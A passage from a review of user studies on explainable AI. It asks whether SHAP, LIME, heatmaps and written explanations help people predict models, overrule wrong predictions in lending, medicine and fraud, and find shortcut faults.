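People might also learn from explanations how a model behaves in new cases. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested this with 173 people, using models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed how the model had classified a review, then edited the review to make the model less confident without changing the reviewer's opinion of the hotel. During training, most groups saw highlighted words after each guess, and the highlights changed as they edited, but no group saw highlights in the test.

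The table gives the results for BERT, an early language model. Guessing at random would be right half the time.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Verdicts reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same weights plus 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

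No explanation significantly improved the guesses. Only the last group reversed significantly more verdicts by editing reviews than the group without explanations. To choose this group's cue words, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT's verdicts on 13,700 other reviews, then listed the 20 words that pushed the linear model most strongly towards each verdict. A list about the model's general behaviour was thus more useful for editing than LIME's explanations of individual reviews.

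The researchers also tested a linear classifier, whose word weights explain it completely. Participants who could see the weights reversed 36.7% of its verdicts, compared with 8.2% for those who could not. In the test, when nobody could see the weights, the two groups reversed 16.0% and 15.0%. People could use an accurate explanation while they could see it but retained little of it. With about 25 people in each group, though, the study could have missed small benefits.

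In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) got better results with only five features. They asked 335 people to predict a model's yes-or-no verdicts on data about wine, forests or incomes. Those shown signed impact scores did significantly better than those given no explanation. But they could use a shortcut, because the scores add up to the model's output. In an earlier study, 20 students thought aloud as they worked, and all those shown signed scores learned to compare the bars on each side. They often considered only the largest bars and turned to the smaller ones if the result was close. A person can predict the verdict correctly this way without understanding why a feature counts for or against it.

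People who had trained with scores also did better when Rawshan and colleagues tested them without scores, which is stronger evidence of learning. The significant differences varied between datasets, however. The result may differ from Arora and colleagues' because five features are easier to remember than the words in a hotel review.

The students used less reliable strategies when the scores showed only the size of a feature's effect and not its direction. Some looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the feature values, and others gave up on the explanation. Rawshan and colleagues tested larger numbers of features, up to nine, only on simulated participants. With signed scores, the simulated participants predicted better as features were added. This is weak evidence about how a person would handle a chart of 500 bars, because the simulated participants could add up every bar without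 getting tired or losing their place.

### Felt and demonstrated understanding

Even a short, correct explanation can fail. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people with university degrees a series of wavy curves and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each one. A peak in one short stretch of the curve meant class A, a valley there meant class B, and the rest of the curve was random. A coloured heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly determined the answer. There was no real AI, so the researchers could control exactly how much of the heatmap covered the correct stretch.

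Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then classified 20 without it.

| Correctness of the explanation | Correct predictions | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Chance was 50%, so the two lower groups learned almost nothing. The difference between 100% and 85% could be a real loss or random variation. The averages also don't show how split the 51 people with fully correct explanations were. Of these, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, but many of the others were close to chance. Among those 23, 12 named the rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas and not the curve underneath.

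People's sense of understanding fell much less than their performance. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With explanations that were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although that group did little better than chance. Baer and colleagues also found that people's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy at between 0.28 and 0.43 when the explanations were fully correct. In the other groups the correlations were mostly close to zero, so the ratings were least informative when the explanations were wrong.

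This weakens the evidence from user surveys, such as FeatureSHAP's median usefulness rating of 4 out of 5. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar gap between what people reported and what they did in their first experiment. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients reported more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients, but they didn't follow those predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was small and did not recur in the second experiment.

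Every participant in Baer and colleagues' study saw an explanation, so we can't tell whether the poor explanations misled people or merely failed to help. The study also tested only one type of error, in which the marked area was shifted sideways. SHAP and LIME can be wrong in other ways, such as giving a feature the wrong sign. The task was also easier than most real ones, because participants had only one place to look and one simple rule to find.

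### The "about seven rules" limit

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that people can understand only up to about seven rules or nodes, which makes it virtually impossible to fully understand the decisions of a sophisticated AI system. They take this figure from a *Harvard Business Review* article by François Candelon, Theodoros Evgeniou and David Martens.

That article is about whether models that people can understand have to be less accurate. According to the summary in INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), the researchers tested many models on nearly 100 datasets. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, states the limit of seven as a fact and attributes it to cognitive load theory, which concerns the mental effort a task requires. But the researchers did not measure how many rules people can understand. They needed a maximum size for a model to count as comprehensible,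 and they chose seven based on that theory.

The number probably goes back to the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Lage and colleagues point out that an item can be a complex "chunk". For example, the nine letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. So a limit of seven items doesn't determine how complicated each rule can be. The limit also concerns memory, and someone with the rules on paper doesn't have to remember them all.

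The experiments don't point to a sharp limit at seven either. Lage and colleagues' participants used ten-line explanations without a clear loss of accuracy, while many of Baer and colleagues' participants failed with a single marked area. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments and found no strong preference for simple rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some subject areas. Seven is a reasonable rule of thumb for a designer, but a regulator would learn more about whether an explanation works by testing it on the people who have to use it.

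### Choosing which cases to read

Anyone checking a whole model also has to decide which cases to read. A bank with ten scores for each of 100,000 applicants has a million scores. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore let the user set a limit of B explanations, and their method, submodular pick, chooses which ones to show.

The method first generates a LIME explanation for every available case. It then looks for a set of cases V that together show as many important features as possible:

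$$c(V) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{features shown in } V} I_j, \qquad I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the LIME weight of feature $j$ in case $i$, and $I_j$ is the feature's overall importance. Each feature counts only once, even if several of the chosen cases contain it. Finding the best set would take too long, so the method repeatedly adds the case that contributes the most new importance. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

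Suppose the bank has four applicants, LIME shows two features for each, and an auditor has time for two explanations. The figures are fictitious.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Late payments | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +16 | −9 | | |
| 2 | +9 | +7 | | |
| 3 | | −9 | −7 | |
| 4 | | | −9 | +4 |
| **Importance** | **5** | **5** | **4** | **2** |

Applicants 1 and 2 each cover 10 points of importance, more than either of the other two. If the method picks applicant 1, applicant 3 would add only 4 points, for late payments, while applicant 4 would add 6. The auditor would then see applicants 1 and 4, who together cover all four features.

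But the auditor never sees applicant 2, the only one whose debt raised the prediction, which could be a fault in the model. The method ignores the signs of the weights, so once one chosen case includes debt, it gains nothing by choosing another for the same feature. It also can't select a case for a feature that LIME left out of the explanation, and it can miss rare features when the budget is small. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, with five documents, five words and a budget of two, the chosen documents cover every word except one.

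The LIME paper, "Why Should I Trust You?", first used simulated users to test submodular pick, its method for choosing which explained cases to show a person. The researchers added ten artificial features that helped predict the answer in the data available to the user but not in new data. They trained pairs of models that were almost equally accurate on the available data but differed by at least 5 percentage points on new data. The simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the model that relied on them less. Over 800 runs, submodular pick led to the better model more often than a random choice of cases, especially when the user saw only a few cases.

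People then had to pick the better of two models that classified texts as being about Christianity or atheism. One had learned from irrelevant details such as email headers, and scored 94.0% on the original test data but only 57.3% on new web pages. The other, trained on cleaner data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Participants saw at most six words from each of six documents per model, and 100 people took part in each version of the experiment. They were good at picking the better model, and did better when submodular pick chose the documents than when the documents were chosen at random.

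This shows that a small sample can reveal a widespread fault. The word "Posting", one of the irrelevant details, appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Rare faults are much harder to find: if a fault affects one case in 1,000, a random sample of ten cases will miss it 99% of the time. Submodular pick may do better if the fault involves a feature that appears in few other explanations, but it does not specifically favor the faulty case when the feature is a common one, such as debt.

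### Clusters and written summaries

Clustering condenses all the explanations instead of selecting a few. An algorithm groups cases with similar impact scores, and the reader sees the average scores for each group. An auditor might learn, for example, that the bank refused one group mainly because of debt and another mainly because of late payments.

Averages can hide the same kind of exception that submodular pick can miss. Suppose an algorithm put the three applicants from the earlier global ranking into one cluster. Their average score for income would be −1, although income raised one applicant's prediction by 16.5 points and lowered another's by 15. A good algorithm would separate these two if it could create enough clusters, but a person would then have more to read. Showing the range of scores and the most unusual case in each cluster would reveal some of what the average hides.

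Another option is to summarise the model itself. Even models made of readable rules can be too large to understand, so *Re-interpreting Rules Interpretability* (2023) describes a large set of rules with a simpler model. The user can control how coarse the description is and how closely it matches the original.

Arora and colleagues' list of cue words is a summary of this kind. In their experiment it helped people change BERT's verdicts, but the imitation of BERT used to produce it matched those verdicts on only 88.2% of the 13,700 reviews. It failed to reproduce the other 1,600 or so, perhaps because BERT responded to combinations of words. An auditor may want to see those reviews in particular, so a summary should come with a list of the cases it gets wrong.

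A language model can also turn a table of scores into ordinary sentences. For the applicant with SHAP scores of +16.5 for income, +14 for debt and −8.5 for a late payment, it might write, "Your income and low debt helped your application, but a late payment held it back." This matches the signs of the scores but leaves out the baseline. The applicant might conclude that the late payment made a large difference, although the model's score would have been only 3 points higher without it. The language model could also add a claim the scores don't support, for instance that a higher income would have led to approval.

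Software can compare the features and directions in the text with the scores and flag any large score that the text omits. Checking what readers will conclude is harder. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an appealing explanation from a language model doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. A summary of another model's scores can be just as appealing when it is wrong. Asking readers whether they found the text clear isn't enough, because many of Baer and colleagues' participants felt that they understood an AI they couldn't predict. A better test would ask readers questions with known answers, such as whether the applicant would have been approved without the late payment.

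## Do explanations help people overrule wrong predictions?

Few researchers have tested whether explanations help people overrule wrong predictions, or tested explanations on people at all. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and searched their titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation". Only 253 matched, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The true share is probably higher, because they didn't search for the common phrase "user study". In an earlier survey they cite, one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested a method on users. Many of the 128 studies were weak. Some merely asked participants whether they found the method explainable, and 13 didn't report how many people took part.

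A loan officer who sees a single prediction has to accept or reject it. An explanation helps with this decision only if it helps the officer tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, however clear it seems.

### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Overreliance means following a wrong prediction, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. People rely on a model appropriately when they do little of either. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) measures overreliance as the share of the model's wrong predictions on which the person also decides wrongly, and underreliance as the share of its correct predictions on which the person decides wrongly.

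*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, lists some studies that report only overall accuracy or how often people agree with the AI, and others that count overreliance separately. The difference matters because people can become more accurate on average while catching fewer of the AI's errors. In a made-up example, loan officers review 100 predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

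| Correct decisions by the officers | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 66 | 10 | 76 |
| With an explanation | 74 | 5 | 79 |

The explanation raised the officers' accuracy from 76% to 79%, but accepting every prediction would have given 80%. With the explanation, officers accepted more of the model's predictions, both right and wrong. Underreliance, the share of correct predictions they rejected, fell from 17.5% to 7.5%. Overreliance, the share of wrong predictions they accepted, rose from 50% to 75%, as they overruled only 5 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10.

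If $p$ is the model's accuracy, $U$ is underreliance and $O$ is overreliance, the officers' accuracy is

$$p\,(1-U) + (1-p)\,(1-O)$$

When a model is right 80% of the time, a one-point drop in underreliance offsets a four-point rise in overreliance. If the model were right only 60% of the time and the officers behaved the same way, the explanation would lower their accuracy from 69.5% to 65.5%. Whether an explanation helps in an experiment can therefore depend on the accuracy of the model the researchers chose. The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight, although an unpaid loan may cost a bank far more than turning away a good customer.

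*AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied people judging tutors' responses with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Novices were more inclined to trust the AI, which made them more accurate overall but also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In most conditions, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone.

### Earlier experiments

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative. The model was right 84% of the time, and each group had around 100 people. One group saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Other groups also saw words highlighted using LIME. For beer reviews, people who saw only the prediction and confidence were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw the words supporting the prediction were right 88%. The highlights made people more accurate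 when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with those predictions less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. People still had to catch the wrong predictions made with high confidence.

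Two studies with the same professional fraud analysts show how much the design of an experiment matters. In Jesus and colleagues' *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three analysts reviewed online purchases with the help of SHAP, LIME or a third method, and the researchers credited the explanations with a gain in accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, then repeated the study under conditions closer to the analysts' real work:

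- **The share of fraud.** Half the purchases in the first study were fraudulent. The second kept the real rate of 15%.
- **The available decisions.** Analysts could now pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
- **The measure of success.** The first study counted correct decisions. The second calculated lost revenue, so a mistake on an expensive purchase counted for more.

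Under these conditions, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that analysts performed better when any of the three methods was added to the model's risk score. The study used 500 real but historical transactions per condition. Among the experiments here, it is the closest to a field study of SHAP and LIME in finance.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also point out a flaw in an early study that seemed to support SHAP. Five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen more accurately with a model and its SHAP explanations than on their own. But none of them used the model without the explanations, so the model's predictions alone may have produced the whole gain.

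In medicine, the best-known test is a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each of three causes was. Some cases included predictions from a standard model, and others included predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations based on the chest X-rays. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

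| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased model, and even that could be chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's faults were visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80.

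In an experiment on prescriptions for sepsis, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found no correlation between how useful doctors rated the explanations and how closely they followed the AI's suggestions.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

People may not read the explanation at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants first decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 73% of the time, and then decided again. Most also saw which features mattered, as highlighting in a table, a bar chart or a text. Among the 283 people analysed, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, which made them about as accurate as the AI.

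Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. Participants spent less than five seconds on the second decision in 44.8% of cases. The researchers later judged that they had hidden the test too well. It also came in the easiest case, where everyone had already agreed with the AI, so people had little reason to read on. But if officers read explanations only when they disagree with the model, the explanations can't help them catch errors they share with the model.

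Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared SHAP with other kinds of explanation. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw a prediction with the model's confidence and its stated accuracy. Four more groups also saw an explanation: a chart of SHAP scores, three similar applicants, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals. The model was right on only five of the eight applications, although participants were told its accuracy was 83%.

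SHAP did not significantly improve accuracy. The estimated effect was positive, with a p-value of 0.035, but Cau and Spano had set a threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. When it was high, the odds that people would follow a prediction more than tripled, although only two of the four confident predictions were right.

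The counterfactuals did better in an exploratory analysis that separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. The estimates suggest nearly all of their benefit came on the applications the model got wrong, where an officer most needs help. This result needs a proper test, because each group had only about 48 people and the analysis wasn't part of the original hypotheses. Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP chart, so a survey of preferences would have favoured SHAP.

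The kind of task also matters. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three experiments, two with visual puzzles and one with questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). In the first, 27 people picked the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a text written by a language model. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

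The second experiment used similar puzzles and divided 100 people into five groups. People with no AI were right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Neither heatmaps nor texts led to a significant improvement over the prediction alone. People who read the texts accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who instead saw the probability of each possible answer corrected 37.5%, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

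The LSAT experiment, with 80 people, had a different result. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that it got six out of ten right.

| What people saw | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
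| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations reduced both underreliance and overreliance, and the group that saw them was the only one to do better than the AI's own 60%. A reader can check a written argument against the question and find the step that fails, but a description of abstract shapes may be harder to check. The experts' explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had limited them to two sentences, so they may have given readers less to check.

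This is a strong result for written explanations, but we can learn little from it about SHAP or LIME, which the experiment didn't include. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of them may be a copying mistake. Even in the best group, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

### What can an explanation add?

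Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work out when an explanation could help. A decision problem has an unknown state (whether the applicant will repay), a set of actions (lend or refuse) and a score $u(a,s)$ for taking action $a$ when the state is $s$. Suppose the officer sees information $V$ before deciding. The best average score anyone could achieve with it is

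$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s) \mid V = v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

For each possible value of the information, an ideal reasoner picks the action with the highest expected score, and $R_V$ is the average of those scores. Guo and colleagues then prove that an explanation $Z$ adds nothing for someone who already has the features $X$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$:

$$R_{X,\,\hat{Y},\,Z} = R_{X,\,\hat{Y}}$$

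The software calculates the explanation from the features and the prediction, so the explanation cannot add any information about the applicant. An ideal reasoner also knows how every combination of features relates to repayment and how often the model is right in each kind of case. No loan officer knows this, so an explanation can still help by making up for what the officer misses. The proof also assumes that the person has every feature the model uses, so an explanation can help when the officer cannot see some of them.

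Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of imperfect decision-maker. The first gets only an unclear picture of the case from the features, and may find it easier to learn from a few impact scores than from a long application form. The second understands the case but chooses carelessly, and can compare the scores with their own knowledge to judge whether the prediction is right. The third doesn't know how the features relate to the outcome or how reliable the model is, so they have no basis for judging an explanation and would need more direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

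Researchers can also use the theory to check whether an experiment is worth running. Suppose 70% of a bank's applicants repay, so an officer who lends to everyone is right 70% of the time. If the best possible use of the application forms is right 85% of the time, the forms can improve accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. If the best possible use of the officers' existing decisions is already right 83% of the time, those decisions capture all but 2 of those points. An explanation of the forms could then add little, however faithful it is.

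Guo and colleagues applied this to two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The table shows how accuracy changed when people saw an explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Influential words highlighted | +10 |
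| | Similar reviews | +8 |
| | Random words highlighted | +7 |
| Positive or negative book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

People are poor at spotting deceptive reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, which left plenty of room for improvement. By contrast, most people can tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations added almost no information beyond what their decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues conclude that the analysis would have predicted the failure on book and beer reviews before anyone ran the experiment.

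The 7-point gain from random highlighting is harder to explain, because that highlighting conveyed no information about the model or the review. Its confidence interval overlaps with that for the real highlighting. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people learned anything from the impact scores. To show that they did, an experiment needs a group that sees meaningless explanations. Few experiments have one, but Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud study did include random and irrelevant explanations.

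### When explanations succeed

Heatmaps have helped most clearly when people knew what they were looking for. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two randomised experiments, in which factory workers looked for defective electronic products and radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Both groups did better with a heatmap and the AI's prediction than with the prediction alone. A defect or lesion has a location, so an expert can check the marked spot for one. The clinicians in the *JAMA* trial had a harder task because they were weighing up causes of respiratory failure from symptoms as well as images, and a heatmap that marks the wrong part of an X-ray doesn't show which diagnosis is right.

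Averages across many studies are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 300 results and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Explanations did not significantly change this gap.

The same researchers now run a version that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, and the advantage was larger when the AI gave an explanation. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The finding on explanations is exploratory, and studies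 with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. It also concerns generative AI, whose explanations may not resemble impact scores.

Studies differ in whether people find out if they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 results. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty interval includes zero. Feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation accompany wrong predictions.

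None of the 74 studies varied the feedback itself, so something else may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned the correct answer after every review and outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but they did just as well without the explanations. Feedback may be necessary for explanations to help, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

Urging people to take more care may not work either. Johnson asked 52 people to diagnose a fictional disease in computer-generated creatures, using an AI that gave no explanations. Some stood to lose a larger bonus for mistakes and read that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer to decide than the others but relied more on the AI when it was wrong. Johnson suggests that people who doubt their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure.

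Loan officers can't easily learn from feedback, because a default may come years after the decision and the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. They could practise on old loans with known outcomes instead, but a little practice may not be enough. In Cau and Spano's study, participants practised on eight applications and saw the correct answer each time, but the SHAP scores made no significant difference to their decisions.

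## Do explanations help developers and auditors find faults in a model?

Explanations have a fair record of confirming faults that developers and auditors already suspect and a patchy record of helping them discover new ones, but they cannot rule faults out. Developers and auditors have advantages over a loan officer who must decide one application, because they can read explanations of many predictions, rerun the model on altered inputs and have it retrained if they find a fault. In the earlier example, the bank's model used an applicant's branch as a stand-in for ethnicity. Confirming this is easier for an auditor who already suspects it than discovering it is for one who has never thought about branches. If the bank wants to assure its regulator that the model uses no stand-in for ethnicity, someone has to rule out even the faults that nobody has identified.

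### Early successes with LIME

The text classifier that learned from email headers scored 94.0% on test data but only 57.3% on new web pages. Ordinary testing missed the fault because the test texts had headers too. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with this problem, and people in an earlier study overlooked it even after studying many of a classifier's mistakes. LIME's lists of words made the reliance on headers easy to see.

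People with no training in machine learning could then repair the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten online workers ten documents each, with ten words from LIME's explanation of each document, and asked them to mark words the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and showed each new version to five more people. A third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although no worker knew these pages existed. It rose more when submodular pick chose the documents than when workers saw a random selection. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average.

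The experiment had no group that deleted words without seeing explanations, so it doesn't measure how much LIME contributed. The workers also knew they were looking for words that didn't belong.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad model. They trained it on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. The model was wrong about two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions before and after they saw LIME's explanations.

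| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but some of it may have come from looking at the same ten pictures twice, since the study had no comparison group that looked again without explanations. Twelve students had already thought of snow before seeing the explanations, so for them LIME confirmed a suspicion. The other 13 who mentioned snow afterwards are better evidence that explanations help people discover a fault.

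### Shortcuts in real systems

Researchers call a fault like the snow a shortcut, or a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists several from earlier work. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo. A pneumonia detector relied on markers in the X-rays that differed between hospitals, some of which had more pneumonia patients than others. Cancer detectors picked up staining patterns from particular scanners or laboratories. Delzer and Bender credit explanation tools with uncovering many such faults, though they don't say which tool exposed which fault.

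*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) cites two similar findings about bias. In one study, LIME showed that a biased model relied on gendered words. In the other, biased models often had high SHAP scores for race and gender.

These cases show that explanations can help people find real faults, but not how often, because nobody can count the faults that explanations didn't reveal. In most of the cases, a person could also point to the feature and knew that it shouldn't matter, as with a copyright tag, which has nothing to do with horses. It is less obvious that a bank branch shouldn't affect a loan decision, because a reader can easily think of an innocent reason why customers of one branch might repay less often.

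### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when users don't know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a signal, such as a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. To check that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. They treated a model as faulty if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time.

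They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model using a measure of visual similarity. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. All four methods are based on gradients, so the study didn't test SHAP or LIME.

| What they compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
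|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's heatmap of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's heatmap of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models' heatmaps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the faulty model's heatmaps highlight the tag, which helps someone who already suspects it. But the second row shows that the heatmaps also highlight the tag quite strongly when the model ignores it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove a fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

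Adebayo and colleagues take the third row to mean that the heatmaps would not alert a user who has only untagged images. By their own scale, though, the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, so there was a visible difference. But an auditor usually has just one model, and a strange heatmap of an untagged image can't highlight a tag that the image doesn't contain.

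To confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a certain signal, the researchers advise explaining inputs that contain the signal, for the class it predicts. Because the explanations can produce false alarms, a developer should then add or remove the signal and see whether the prediction changes, as the researchers did to check their own models. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem is another reason not to rely on the scores alone.

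Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. These are the median answers for a faulty model:

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
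| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the model. Those scores come from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept, such as stripes, that the user has to think of first. Heatmaps had some effect on people without a warning, whose median was 4 for a normal model and 3 for a faulty one. This suggests that the heatmaps raised doubts without leading to a firm rejection.

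*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response from the same year, is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown signals and argues that some may be effective.

Software can also search for unexpected patterns across many heatmaps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heatmaps, so that each group may represent a different way of reaching a decision. In an example from Delzer and Bender, half the images of the digit 0 were red and all other images were white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the model recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. A person still has to look at each group and decide whether its strategy is legitimate. In Delzer and Bender's tests, SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut.

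### Planted faults as a test

Researchers often plant faults in a model so that they know which features an explanation should highlight. With a real model, nobody can say for certain. Comparing the explanation with what people consider important doesn't solve this, because a model may reach the right answer for reasons no person would use. For text classifiers, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends inserting certain words as a shortcut in the training data, verifying that the trained model uses them, and checking whether the explanation ranks them near the top.

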